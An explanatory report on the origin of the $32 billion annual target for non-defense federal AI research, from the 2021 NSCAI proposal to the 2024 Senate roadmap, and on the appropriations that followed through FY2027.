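# The Senate AI Working Group's 2024 target of $32 billion a year for federal AI research

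## Where the $32 billion came from: the commission's 2021 proposal

In May 2024 four US senators, two from each party, asked the federal government to spend at least $32 billion a year on non-defense artificial intelligence (AI). They took the figure from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), an advisory body. In March 2021 the commission had urged Congress to reach that level by fiscal year 2026.

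### How Congress provides research money

The US government budgets by fiscal year (FY), which runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named for the calendar year in which it ends, so FY2026 ended on 30 September 2026. Each fiscal year has three sets of figures: the request, which the President sends to Congress; the enacted level, which Congress provides; and the actual, which agencies report afterwards.

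Congress funds agencies in two steps. An authorization law permits a program and may suggest a sum for it. Only an appropriation provides the money, and Congress can appropriate less than it authorized, or nothing. For example, the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorized increases for the National Science Foundation (NSF), the Department of Energy and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but Congress then gave all three well under the authorized levels, according to the Atlantic Council's *Artificial Intelligence Technology & Innovation*.

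Congress is supposed to pass its regular appropriations before each October. When it misses the date, it usually passes a continuing resolution, a stopgap law that keeps agencies running at about the previous year's level. This badly disrupts a plan that depends on doubling spending every year. Continuing resolutions also make it hard to see where AI money goes, as the Special Competitive Studies Project, a policy group, complained when it tried to add up five years of AI funding (SCSP, 2024). Congress can also designate money as an emergency appropriation, which does not count against spending caps.

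The $32 billion target covers only non-defense spending. The budget separates national defense from everything else, but this division does not exactly match the departments. The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains nuclear weapons, is part of the Department of Energy but counts as defense.

### The commission and its reasons

Congress created the commission in 2018 to study AI as a matter of national security, and it published its final report in March 2021. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, chaired it, with Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, as vice chair. The other thirteen members included Safra Catz, chief executive of Oracle; Andrew Jassy, who ran Amazon's cloud business and was about to become Amazon's chief executive; Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist; and Andrew Moore, head of AI at Google's cloud business.

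So four serving executives of companies that sell computing to the government were helping to decide how much the government should spend on AI. Moore and Horvitz abstained from two chapters of the report because of the apparent conflict of interest, including chapter 11, which contains the $32 billion, according to VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report*. VentureBeat mentioned no abstention by Catz or Jassy. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, also sued the commission over transparency while the commission was drafting a call for more transparency in government AI, according to Defense One (2021).

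How much the conflict matters depends on where the money would have gone. Most of the programs that chapter 11 describes would pay universities. An exception is the National AI Research Resource, a pool of computing power and data for academics, which the commission wanted to build on commercial technology to avoid the cost of starting a government data center. This would have brought cloud companies some business, but not very much at $30 million a year. Companies could have gained more from the billions that the commission did not assign to any program.

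The commission's case for public money began with universities. NSCAI's *First Quarter Recommendations* (2020), a memo to Congress, reported that over five years federal funding for computer science had risen by 12.7 percent while tenure-track positions in the field had grown by 118 percent. More professors were competing for nearly the same money, and the success rate of grant proposals fell. Academics also left for companies at a growing pace, and those who left stopped training students. By its final report, the commission had concluded that the domestic supply of AI specialists was falling behind the needs of both government and industry.

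The commission had some direct evidence of unmet demand for research funding. In 2019 the NSF funded $188 million of core AI research and turned away another $178 million in highly rated proposals for lack of money, according to NSCAI's *Accelerating AI Innovation*, the detailed plan that accompanies chapter 11. In 2018 it funded $165 million and turned away $185 million.

The commission considered its proposal urgent because of China. In the summary of NSCAI's *Final Report*, the commissioners warned that China could overtake the United States in AI within a decade if trends did not change, and they rejected "incremental toggles to federal research budgets" as an answer. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work also worried that soon only a few big companies and powerful states might be able to afford the largest breakthroughs.

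The commission's last reason was that some research important to the country might attract little private investment. Its examples included methods for testing AI systems, defenses against attacks on them, privacy protection and risk assessment. This is probably its strongest argument, because the United States was not short of AI research in total. An estimate cited by the commission put spending on AI research by five American technology firms at $80.5 billion in 2018 alone. Public money made sense where companies left gaps or drew researchers away from universities, but the case for filling those gaps does not obviously support any particular total. Parts of the list are also out of date. It included learning without labeled data and "more general AI", both of which companies have since pursued at enormous expense. CSIS's *Federal R&D Funding Matters for U.S. AI Leadership* put private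 AI investment in the United States above $109 billion for 2024.

### From $1 billion to $32 billion

The commission started with a much smaller request. In the memo of March 2020 it asked Congress to double non-defense AI research from about $1 billion to $2 billion for FY2021. The baseline was $973 million, the total that agencies had requested for FY2020 under a new system of counting. This time the commission said who should get the increase:

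| Recipient | Increase for FY2021 |
|---|---|
| National Science Foundation | $450 million |
| Department of Energy | $300 million |
| National Institutes of Health | $125 million |
| Fellowships and scholarships at several agencies | $100 million |
| NASA | $75 million |
| NIST | $50 million |

The lines add up to $1.1 billion, although the commission wrote "approximately $1 billion". The difference is about what one would expect, since $100 million of the Energy Department's share was for the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is on the defense side of the budget. The NSF's share consisted of $300 million for core research grants, $100 million for AI institutes at universities and $50 million for work on chips.

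The commission attached two conditions to its request. The money had to raise agencies' total budgets, and agencies could not use it to relabel work they already did. The first condition mattered in 2020 because the President had promised in his FY2021 budget to double AI research by 2022 while cutting federal research as a whole by 9 percent. The commission also wanted funding to grow gradually, and it described the doubling as the first of several increases, sized so as not to "flood the environment". In October 2020, NSCAI's *Interim Report and Third Quarter Recommendations* (2020) added some of the smaller programs that later appeared in the final report, including awards for individual researchers and for teams.

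Five months later, the commission had replaced the gradual approach with a plan to double spending every year until it reached $32 billion. It published two versions of this plan, which reach the target a year apart. Under the text of the plan for chapter 11, Congress would double investment annually "from the baseline of $1 billion in Fiscal Year 2020". Five doublings would bring spending to $32 billion in FY2025. Appendix E of the report, NSCAI's *Funding Recommendation Table*, starts at $2 billion in FY2022 and reaches $32 billion in FY2026. The last column below is for a new agency that the commission proposed alongside the increase.

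| Fiscal year | Doubling from $1 billion in FY2020 | Path in Appendix E | Proposed National Technology Foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $1 billion | | |
| 2021 | $2 billion | | |
| 2022 | $4 billion | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| 2023 | $8 billion | $4 billion | $5 billion |
| 2024 | $16 billion | $8 billion | $10 billion |
| 2025 | $32 billion | $16 billion | $15 billion |
| 2026 | | $32 billion | $20 billion |
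| Total, FY2022–26 | | $62 billion | $51 billion |

The 2020 memo suggests why. It had asked for $2 billion in FY2021, the amount that doubling from FY2020 would give, but the administration proposed only $1.5 billion for that year, and by March 2021 Congress had already passed the year's appropriations. The commission therefore seems to have moved the $2 billion to FY2022, the first budget still open, and delayed each later step by a year. CSIS later used the dates in the appendix, and the target should be judged against those.

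More than half of the $62 billion falls in the last year, because each doubling adds as much as the whole of the previous year's spending. An increase from $1.5 billion to $2 billion would have been unremarkable, but going from $16 billion to $32 billion would have required $16 billion of new money in a single budget, nearly twice what the entire NSF received in FY2021 ($8.5 billion). Over the six years from FY2020, the average growth rate is about 78 percent a year.

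The commission's precedent for a surge in research funding was the American response to Sputnik, the Soviet satellite launched in 1957. The NSF's budget rose from $40 million in FY1958 to $134 million the next year and nearly $500 million by 1968, about a twelvefold increase in a decade. The commission wanted funding for AI research to grow thirty-two-fold in six years. In Appendix E, it noted that funding for semiconductor research should rise "as absorptive capacity increases", meaning as laboratories became able to use the money well, but it attached no such note to AI funding.

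Congress had just authorized much slower growth in funding. *AI Advocates Seek Vast Expansion of New National Initiative* (Peterson, 2021) reported that the National AI Initiative Act, which became law on 1 January 2021, authorized a little over $1 billion for that year across three non-defense agencies. For FY2025, the act authorized $1.06 billion for the NSF, $262 million for the Department of Energy and $93 million for NIST. The total was about $1.4 billion, compared with the $16 billion the commission wanted for that year.

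### Three figures that readers confuse with the target

The National Technology Foundation, the proposed agency in the table, was to take discoveries from the laboratory toward the market, accepting more risk than the NSF does. Its budget would reach $20 billion a year by FY2026, but only part of that would count toward the $32 billion. The commission named the Foundation as one of several agencies that would distribute the $32 billion. The Foundation would also cover biotechnology, quantum computing, semiconductors, robotics, advanced networks, manufacturing and energy. Its planned budgets for FY2023 and FY2024 are each larger than all planned non-defense spending on AI in that year, so part of the money must have been for other things. The commission did not specify AI's share. If AI took an equal eighth, the Foundation would supply $2.5 billion of the $32 billion, and existing agencies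 would have to spend the other $29.5 billion.

A similar idea was already before Congress. Peterson noted that Senator Chuck Schumer was promoting a bill to spend $100 billion over five years on priority technologies through an enlarged and renamed NSF. Schumer, later one of the four senators behind the 2024 request, had first discussed it at a conference the commission hosted in 2019.

The commission also wanted total federal research spending to reach at least 1 percent of gross domestic product by growing about $15 billion a year for five years. If each year's spending were $15 billion higher than the last, the annual total would end up $75 billion higher, with AI accounting for about two-fifths of the increase. The Conference Board's *Maintaining the US Lead in Science and Technology* put federal research spending at roughly $200 billion a year, with nearly three-quarters going to national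 security and biomedical research and a little over $50 billion to all other fields. A $32 billion AI program would have been large compared with those other fields, even with some of the money going to the National Institutes of Health.

Newspapers mostly quoted $40 billion, a figure from Schmidt and Work's letter. They called "the $40 billion we recommend" for federal AI research a "modest down payment" and said they expected hundreds of billions in the years ahead. They did not break the sum down, but it is consistent with the $32 billion plus the $8 billion a year that the commission wanted for AI research at the Department of Defense. The Washington Times (2021) reported it as a call for $40 billion now, although the two lines in Appendix E total only $10 billion for the first year. Peterson described it as $40 billion of additional annual spending, which is closer, but the government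 was already spending about $2.5 billion on the two areas. Research Professional News' *Academics, industry and officials say $1bn annual public funding should be $32bn* applied the "down payment" phrase to the $32 billion.

### What the number rests on

Appendix E allows a rough test of whether the commission reached $32 billion by adding up program costs. It lists the $32 billion as a single line, assigned to "multiple agencies", but gives separate prices for the smaller programs of chapter 11. For FY2026 these are $250 million for team research awards, $125 million for awards to individual researchers, $30 million for the National AI Research Resource, and $25 million each for a data program and an open knowledge network, a shared public store of facts for AI systems to draw on. These total $455 million, and regional clusters of technology firms add at most another $200 million, bringing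 the priced programs to about 2 percent of the target. Even if one counts the Foundation's whole $20 billion as AI spending, which overstates it, more than $11 billion is not tied to any program.

Good evidence supports some of the small items. The commission asked for 30 more AI institutes at $20 million each over five years, or $120 million a year in total, and the NSF had told it that more than 30 deserving proposals for institutes had gone unfunded. With the $178 million of rejected grant proposals, the known backlog comes to about $300 million a year. That is a reasonable argument for much of the first doubling, but it gives little support for the fifth, although better funding would presumably have drawn more applicants.

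The remaining explanations for the figure are repeated doubling and a comparison with biomedical research. MeriTalk's *NSCAI Proposes Doubling Annual AI R&D Funding*, a report on the commission's draft, noted that the increases would bring AI close to federal spending on biomedical research. SCSP later gave the same explanation and described the $32 billion as "a strategic spending goal – not a strategic end". Since 32 is a power of two, the doubling may well have come first, and the commission may have used the biomedical comparison to show that the result was not absurd. Or the commission may have chosen a level first and then found that five doublings would reach it. In either case, the number reflects the commission's view that AI was roughly as important as medicine, and is not an estimate of what a defined body of research would cost.

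Other expert groups with similar concerns proposed different totals at the time. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, wanted $25 billion a year by 2025, and a White House advisory council wanted $10 billion by 2030, according to VentureBeat's *White House advisory council calls on U.S. to increase AI funding*. In a note at the foot of Appendix E, the commission calls all its own figures "initial estimates" for Congress and the executive branch to consider.

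## What the senators asked for in May 2024

Congress largely ignored the commission's $32 billion recommendation for two and a half years. Chuck Schumer, by then the Senate majority leader, took it up in October 2023, and in May 2024 he and three colleagues made it the main spending proposal of their plan for AI.

### The AI Insight Forums

Schumer formed the working group in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. He brought in Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, and two Republicans, Todd Young of Indiana and Mike Rounds of South Dakota. AI falls under many Senate committees, and the four wanted senators to learn about it together before the committees wrote bills. They held three briefings that summer and then nine "AI Insight Forums" between September and December, with more than 150 experts. The forums were closed to the public. Schumer said in *Majority Leader Schumer Floor Remarks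 On The Release Of The Roadmap* that over 70 senators attended at least one.

The $32 billion figure came up at the second forum, on innovation, on 24 October 2023. Some of the guests at the forums knew the figure well. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group's *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually called the roadmap, lists the participants. Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the commission, attended the first forum as chair of the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP). SCSP's chief executive, Ylli Bajraktari, attended the first and second forums.

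In his closing remarks that day, Schumer said that almost all the experts wanted sustained federal investment, and he cited the commission for the amount. "The minimum number that was talked about was $32 billion," The Hill quoted him as saying, and he added that even the Republicans in the room agreed. Calling it a minimum was a small change, which the roadmap kept. The passage that HSToday quoted from the commission's report gives $32 billion as the level to reach by 2026, without "at least."

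After the same forum, TIME reported, Rounds described a need for $8 billion the next year, $16 billion the year after and then $32 billion, which still matched the commission's schedule to 2026.

### The wording of the request

The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group published its 31-page roadmap on 15 May 2024. The target takes up one sentence, in which the senators encourage the executive branch and the Senate Appropriations Committee "to continue assessing" how to meet the need for AI investment in the normal budget process. The goal is for spending to rise "as soon as possible" to the commission's proposed level of "at least $32 billion per year for (non-defense) AI innovation".

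The request is not binding, because the roadmap is not a bill and the working group had no power to appropriate money. It is also mild, since appropriators could satisfy its literal wording by assessing the matter indefinitely. Rumman Chowdhury, an AI researcher who briefed the group, called the roadmap "a guidance document" in Roll Call's *Senate AI ‘road map’ potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* (2024). Schumer likewise told the Senate that committees do the legislating and that the roadmap gave them a foundation.

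The senators also named no year. They did not explain why they dropped the dates Rounds had used in October, but keeping the commission's deadline would have meant asking for roughly a tenfold increase in two budgets. *Senate AI Blueprint Proposes 'Emergency' R&D Surge* (Ambrose, 2024) puts non-defense spending on AI research at about $3 billion in FY2023, and by May 2024 Congress had only the FY2025 and FY2026 budgets left to write before the deadline.

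Several news reports restored the 2026 date. Michigan Public's *A bipartisan group of senators unveils a plan to tackle artificial intelligence* (2024), a story from NPR, described the goal as "$32 billion by 2026", and The Hill did the same. The Washington Times (2024) correctly attributed the date to the commission. Jalonick's Associated Press story, *Chuck Schumer-led group calls for $32 billion emergency spending on AI* (2024), made a different error, reporting that the senators wanted at least $32 billion "over the next three years". That would be less than $11 billion a year, about a third of what they asked for. Schumer may have contributed to the confusion, because in his floor speech he recommended "a $32 billion surge in emergency funding", which sounds like a single payment.

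The senators endorsed the commission's proposal without its FY2026 date, so they never missed a deadline of their own. Measuring funding against that date is a fair test only of the commission's proposal.

### What counts as "AI innovation"

The commission had asked for $32 billion for AI research and development (R&D), but the senators asked for that amount for "AI innovation", a term they did not define. The change matters because the senators followed the target with a list of twelve priorities for emergency money, and several of them are not research. The right-hand column below sorts the priorities by the ordinary meaning of research; the senators did not sort them this way.

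| Priority on the senators' list | Is it AI research? |
|---|---|
| A research effort across the Energy and Commerce departments, NSF, NIST, the National Institutes of Health, NASA and other agencies | Yes |
| The National AI Research Resource and AI institutes | Yes |
| "AI Grand Challenge" programs, modeled partly on the private XPRIZE | Yes |
| AI testing at NIST, the U.S. AI Safety Institute, and overdue work on NIST's buildings | Yes, except the buildings |
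| Research on future high-end AI chips | Partly |
| Research combining AI and robotics | Partly |
| A facility for discovering new materials with AI | Partly |
| AI in critical infrastructure, smart cities and transport | Partly |
| CHIPS and Science Act accounts that Congress had not fully funded | Mostly broader |
| Information technology, software and staff for the bureau that enforces export controls | No |
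| Election security grants for local officials | No |
| Modern information technology for federal agencies | No |

The CHIPS and Science Act accounts probably matter most here because they are large. They include regional technology hubs, technician training and an NSF directorate that supports many technologies besides AI. SCSP calculated that this directorate alone was billions of dollars short of its authorized level, and that NIST's laboratory programs were more than $400 million short. The senators wanted to fund the accounts, "particularly those related to AI", but this wording does not exclude the others.

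The emergency money was meant to fill the gap between current spending and $32 billion, so everything on the list would presumably count toward the target. That makes the target easier to meet on paper. If Congress gave technology hubs a billion dollars, a supporter could count all of it as progress, even if most of the hubs worked on batteries or medical devices. It also makes the target harder to check. The government publishes a yearly count of AI research but not of "AI innovation", and to produce one it would have to decide how much of the cost of a new laboratory roof at NIST to include.

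There is still a good argument for applying the narrower definition, because the senators presented $32 billion as the commission's number, and that number was for research. Ambrose also described the target as R&D spending, while noting that some of the money would go to broader priorities. The commission had not been perfectly strict either. It wanted to send part of the $32 billion through a foundation that would also cover seven other technologies, but it never proposed to pay for election security out of the AI research budget.

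### Regular appropriations and an emergency bill

The senators proposed two ways to find the money. The first was the regular appropriations process, where AI would compete with everything else Congress funds. Ambrose pointed out that spending caps were in force for FY2024 and FY2025, so a large increase for AI would have had to come out of other programs.

The second was an emergency appropriation, outside the caps. The senators encouraged the Appropriations Committee to write one with the other committees concerned. Spending was about $3 billion, so the appropriation had to provide about $29 billion more a year. Schumer had some reason to think this could work. He had been a main architect of the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, which provided emergency money for semiconductors on a similar scale. At the launch, he said, "We're going to figure out the best way to get it done."

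An emergency bill was an awkward way to meet this target, however, because the senators wanted $32 billion every year and such bills normally provide money once or for a fixed period. When the money ran out, Congress would have had to pass another emergency bill or move the spending into the regular budget, where the caps or their successors would apply. That uncertainty would have affected research groups that hire students for five years.

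Any bill also had to pass the Republican-controlled House. Schumer planned to meet Speaker Mike Johnson, and Young had been talking to Jay Obernolte, the Republican co-chair of the House task force on AI. Young expected House members to receive the roadmap well, according to Roll Call's *Schumer proposes $32 billion annual spending under AI road map*.

In the roadmap, the senators supported defense funding "commensurate with the requirements" of national security but gave no amount. At the press conference, Schumer said he expected defense spending to be "probably about as large as the non-defense", which implies a total of about $64 billion a year. The commission had wanted only $8 billion a year for AI research at the Department of Defense, about a quarter of what Schumer suggested. Part of the difference may be that Schumer was including more than research. In December 2023, he had called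 for more money to buy military AI as well as to develop it, in *Senator Schumer Closing Remarks* (Schumer 2023). The roadmap's defense list also includes command systems, logistics and computing facilities.

### The case for more public research

The economic argument for the target starts with spillovers, the benefits of research to people who did not pay for it. A company cannot charge for most of these benefits, so it does less research than would be best for society, and public funding can make up some of the difference. CSIS applied this argument to AI and added that public and private research are complements. Government pays for early ideas that companies turn into products, so more public funding leads to more private development. Its examples include federal support for the first AI program in the 1950s, the first chatbot in the 1960s and medical diagnosis systems in the 1970s.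 SCSP gave a more recent example, the NSF's funding in the 1980s of early work on reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and reward that companies now use to make chatbots.

Universities have since fallen behind in equipment. *AI innovation*, an Atlantic Council brief by deBlanc-Knowles and Pan (2026), cited a Stanford report that academics with access to AI computing typically have one to eight AI chips, while researchers in industry may have thousands. The brief warned that relying too much on companies would narrow the range of approaches tried and reduce the supply of trained people those companies depend on.

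These are good reasons for public AI research, and quite possibly for spending much more than $3 billion on it, but they give little basis for choosing between $10 billion and $32 billion. The government's early successes are even some evidence against the larger figure, because they cost little. As late as FY2020, all non-defense agencies together spent only about $1 billion a year on AI research.

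Supporters' own estimates for computing-heavy programs are well below the target, though they can fairly argue that AI research has become far more expensive. SCSP cited a projection that the largest models would cost more than $1 billion each by 2027. A federal task force recommended $2.6 billion over six years for the National AI Research Resource, or about $430 million a year. SCSP estimated that a Department of Energy program to build large AI models for science and security would need $2.4 billion a year. Together these come to less than $3 billion a year, a tenth of the gap. SCSP also warned against "blanket increases in dollar amounts" and called for a spending strategy, though it kept the $32 billion as its benchmark.

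The senators relied more on competition with China. Insurance Journal's *US Senators Unveil AI Policy Roadmap, Seek Government Funding Boost* (2024) quoted Rounds as saying that "China now spends probably about 10 times more than we do on AI development." He must have meant government spending, because ten times total American spending, including private investment, would be around a trillion dollars. That would put Chinese government spending at about $30 billion a year, roughly the same as the target. Rounds was right to say "probably," because estimates of Chinese government spending are very uncertain. Axios' *A $100 billion proposal to boost U.S. AI funding* (2019) noted that national totals were hard to find.

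### Objections and replies

One objection to the target is that private AI investment was already more than three times as large, at $109 billion in 2024. CSIS replied that private money goes mainly to late-stage research and commercialization, and that companies neglect work with little short-term return, such as privacy, cybersecurity and interpretability (the study of what happens inside AI models). The comparison also somewhat overstates private research, because the $109 billion pays for products and data centers as well as science. But CSIS's argument is weaker for AI than for most fields, because leading AI companies do a good deal of basic research and several have interpretability teams. The better case for public funding is that universities publish more openly and can work on problems that no company has a reason to solve.

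Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation welcomed the roadmap, but argued that better AI brings few benefits unless people use it, and wanted a national plan for adoption. *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation* (Miller and Hendrix, 2024) collects Omaar's statement and some twenty others. DeBlanc-Knowles and Pan partly agree with Omaar. They report that 38 percent of firms in the information sector use AI, compared with 13 percent in manufacturing and 8 percent in transportation, and they recommend incentives for adoption as well as research funding.

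Civil-society groups made the angriest criticism. On 20 May 2024 they published *Put the Public in the Driver's Seat* (Friends of the Earth, 2024), a "shadow report" meant as an alternative to the senators' document. EPIC (2024), one of the groups that wrote it, counted 53 organizations and advocates behind it. The groups complained that the senators offered $32 billion of public money for AI research while committing to no rules against the harm AI does in hiring, housing, policing and welfare. They blamed the forums, where by their figures 41 percent of participants had ties to the technology industry.

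The groups wanted Congress to pay for tools that test companies' claims, and to judge research proposals partly by their social and environmental effects. They feared that under the senators' plan much of the money would go to the largest technology companies through contracts for computing. Kak and Myers West, who direct the AI Now Institute, made the same point about the $32 billion. The worry is reasonable, since a program of that size could easily spend billions on computing. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist who spoke at the second forum, said that participants had repeatedly urged support for research on AI's place in society, but that the senators had chosen narrow technical projects for their list.

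Schumer answered critics that the plan was "balanced". He counted safeguards as a form of innovation, and the list does include the AI Safety Institute and research on transparency, privacy and security. He also said he would not hold back finished bills while others were being prepared. The critics were right about the emphasis, because the senators gave a figure for spending but asked committees only to "consider" or "explore" legislation on many of the safeguards. However, the shadow report's claim that the roadmap "pledges" $32 billion is too strong. The roadmap only recommended the spending, which was as optional as the safeguards. Industry groups welcomed the roadmap, including BSA, which represents Microsoft and Oracle.

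The remaining objection was the cost. Federal Budget IQ (2021), a newsletter on federal spending, had already advised readers to treat the commission's whole program, more than $170 billion over several years, as "aspirational" because of budget limits. An emergency bill would have avoided the caps, but Congress would still have had to borrow the money unless it raised taxes or cut other spending. Rounds replied that the investment would "pay dividends" to taxpayers in the long term. Past returns on federal research make this plausible for a moderate increase, but they are much weaker evidence for a tenfold one, because the best proposals normally get funded first and additional money goes to weaker ones.

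Supporters have since disagreed about whether to keep the target. Nearly five years after the commission's report, CSIS conceded that, with federal research budgets shrinking, the original target "may no longer be feasible", though it still called the need for public investment urgent. In June 2026, with four months of the fiscal year left, deBlanc-Knowles and Pan wrote that doubling the budget every year until it reached $32 billion "remains a worthy goal", but they omitted the target date, as the senators had.

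## What Congress provided after the roadmap

Congress never provided anything close to $32 billion a year. In the two budgets it completed after May 2024, most civilian research agencies received about as much as before or slightly less. By 2026 their supporters in Congress were mainly trying to prevent cuts.

### The spending caps and the emergency bill

When the senators published the roadmap, the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 already capped non-defense appropriations at $703.65 billion for FY2024 and $710.69 billion for FY2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Exemptions to the Fiscal Responsibility Act's Discretionary Spending Limits*. If Congress exceeded a cap, the President had to cut programs more or less across the board. The caps let all non-defense programs together grow by about $7 billion, or 1 percent, from FY2024 to FY2025, while the senators wanted about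 $29 billion more for AI alone.

Congress also could not add funding in FY2024 without cutting something else or using an exemption. The Congressional Budget Office's *Final Sequestration Report for Fiscal Year 2024* (2024), published a month before the roadmap, found that Congress had already appropriated up to the limits for that year.

Emergency spending was the obvious exemption to use, because the law allowed it "up to any amount", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Discretionary Spending Caps in the Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023*. Senior appropriators were willing to use it. Patty Murray, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Appropriations Committee, called the FY2025 caps "grossly inadequate" in a June 2024 speech in the Congressional Record. The American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported that she and Susan Collins, the committee's top Republican, agreed in July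 to seek $13.5 billion above the cap for non-defense programs and $21 billion for defense.

The $13.5 billion is probably the best guide to how much emergency money senators of both parties would accept in 2024. That money was for all civilian programs, and even if AI research had received all of it, it would have closed less than half of the gap.

The four senators do not appear to have introduced an emergency AI bill, and neither chamber appears to have voted on one. In December, Axios (2024) reviewed what had happened to that year's AI proposals and mentioned the $32 billion goal but no bill to fund it.

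By then congressional leaders were working on something smaller. Schumer and House Speaker Mike Johnson spent the autumn trying to attach a package of AI bills, some on research, to legislation Congress had to pass before the end of the year. The talks collapsed in the first week of December because key lawmakers preferred to wait for the new Congress and administration, according to Dowdall's *Congress makes incremental progress on AI policy*. Schumer told the Senate that Republican senators had walked away from the talks after the November election.

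A few Senate Republicans, including Ted Cruz, the incoming chair of the Commerce Committee, had been holding up several of the bills for months. According to Axios, Cruz saw bills such as the one authorizing the AI Safety Institute as an extension of the Biden administration's approach to regulation. He objected to what the programs would do rather than to their cost, so a cheaper package might well have failed too.

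### FY2025: a year at the old level

The Senate committee's regular bill for FY2025 was fairly generous by recent standards. It would have raised the NSF's budget from $9.06 billion to $9.55 billion, according to the Computing Research Association (2024). The House version would have provided $9.3 billion, and the CHIPS and Science Act had authorized $16.7 billion, according to Axios (2024).

Congress enacted neither version. In December 2024 it passed a stopgap continuing resolution that ran to mid-March. Axios (2024) noted that this left the NSF and NIST among the agencies hoping for more money in the new year. In March 2025 Congress passed another continuing resolution that kept research funding at FY2024 levels for the rest of the fiscal year, the first full budget year after the roadmap.

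The NSF could not spend all of the $9.06 billion that Congress had appropriated for it. The total included $234 million for building large research facilities, which Congress had designated as emergency money. President Trump declined to treat the need as an emergency, which made the $234 million unavailable, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research and Development (R&D) Funding* (2026).

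Money designated as emergency spending in that law became available only if the President agreed with the designation. If Congress had funded the senators' AI research plan on the same terms, a president who disliked the plan could have blocked the money without vetoing the bill.

### FY2026: the year of the target

The commission had wanted spending to reach $32 billion in FY2026, which began with a government shutdown. Congress then held most programs at FY2025 levels with a stopgap and did not finish the main research budgets until January and February 2026.

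President Trump had proposed cutting non-defense research from $91.9 billion in FY2025 to $60.3 billion, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Federal budget authority for R&D and R&D plant, by budget function*. The proposed cut of $31.6 billion was nearly as large as the annual AI target.

Congress rejected most of it. The table uses Congressional Research Service figures for the five agencies that account for about 92 percent of the research money in the President's request.

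| Agency | FY2025 enacted | FY2026 request | FY2026 enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense (research and testing) | $143.7 billion | $143.2 billion | $148.6 billion |
| National Institutes of Health | $47.0 billion | $27.9 billion | $47.5 billion |
| NASA | $24.8 billion | $18.8 billion | $24.4 billion |
| Department of Energy (research and related work) | $21.1 billion | $17.8 billion | $21.0 billion |
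| National Science Foundation | $9.1 billion | $3.9 billion | $8.8 billion |

All five received more than the President had requested, and the NSF received more than twice the requested amount. But NASA, the Energy Department and the NSF received less than the year before, and the National Institutes of Health gained only 1 percent. These figures are not adjusted for inflation, so the real losses were somewhat larger.

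Congress gave the NSF 3 percent less in FY2026, only about half of the $17.8 billion that the CHIPS and Science Act had authorized for the agency that year. The statutory caps no longer applied, so they were not the reason for the cut or the shortfall.

Enacted figures may also overstate how much money reached researchers. The Congressional Research Service warned in April 2026 that grant terminations, frozen funds and staff reductions could affect how agencies used their budgets.

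Congress provided a large new sum for defense research outside the regular appropriations process. In July 2025 Republicans passed a budget law, H.R. 1, through reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The President's FY2026 budget had included $37.1 billion in research money expected from this law, more than the whole AI target, all of it for the Department of Defense.

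The final law also contained research provisions for the Energy Department. The Congressional Research Service does not give an AI figure for either department. Any AI work in the defense share would fall outside the senators' non-defense target. The law is unlikely to have closed much of the gap, since the administration's research totals had included no money from it for civilian agencies.

H.R. 1 weakens the argument that $32 billion was too much for Congress to find, because a united majority provided a sum of that size for research it considered urgent. But it did so in a single law, and the senators had wanted the money every year.

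### FY2027: another stopgap

In April 2026 the President again asked Congress to cut the NSF by about 55 percent, to $3.96 billion. The request would also have cut NIST from $1.85 billion to $854 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)* (2026).

Appropriators resisted again, though the two chambers differed. The House committee proposed $7 billion for the NSF, a 20 percent cut, while the Senate committee's bill, released in mid-November, would keep it at about $8.83 billion. These figures come from *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, an analysis by the advocacy group Stand Up for Science Foundation. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* lists $1.1 billion for NIST. The committee names AI among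 the fields it wants to support, but neither chamber's bill would provide the large increase the senators had sought.

None of this was law by early December 2026. The House had passed a stopgap on 1 September that ran to 11 December (ABC News, *House passes funding bill, avoiding shutdown ahead of midterm elections*, 2026). Mike Rounds, one of the roadmap's four authors and by then a member of the Appropriations Committee, expected another stopgap lasting until February or March. He had heard nobody talk about finishing the regular bills (Trapnell, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*, 2026).

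On 7 December even the stopgap was in doubt. According to *Congress Struggles to Finalize a Plan to Avert a Shutdown* (Rosenberg, 2026), Senate leaders wanted to put it in a large year-end package with the defense policy bill and a farm bill, while House leaders reportedly preferred to pass it alone. The negotiators were arguing about munitions and military action against Iran. Either plan would leave the FY2027 research budgets unsettled until 2027.

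### The programs on the senators' list

The NSF was the most important research agency on the list. For FY2026 the administration proposed cutting the agency's budget by more than half but requested $655 million for its AI research, 3 percent more than in FY2024. AI's share of the budget would have grown from about 7 percent to 17 percent. Funding for almost all the other technologies that the administration listed as priorities would have fallen, including semiconductors (by 54 percent) and biotechnology (by 30 percent).

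Congress kept the NSF's budget near its old level and gave no exact amount for AI. The Senate committee directed the agency to spend at least as much on AI research as in FY2024, and the final agreement adopted that instruction. This protected existing work, but it did not start the growth the senators had wanted, because the minimum was set at the level of two years earlier.

The senators had also named the NSF's technology directorate, which draws on the agency's main research account. Congress gave that account $7.2 billion a year in FY2025 and FY2026. In its *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate committee promised "targeted investments" that include the directorate's programs.

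The National AI Research Resource has remained a pilot since 2024. Supporters wanted to make it permanent through the CREATE AI Act. Axios (2024) reported that the House Science Committee approved the act in September 2024 and that it was then a leading candidate for inclusion in the annual defense policy bill. Semafor reported that some conservatives worried about the cost of buying computing power for academics. By December the act was among the proposals likely to be left behind, according to Engine's *Startup News Digest 12/06/24* (2024).

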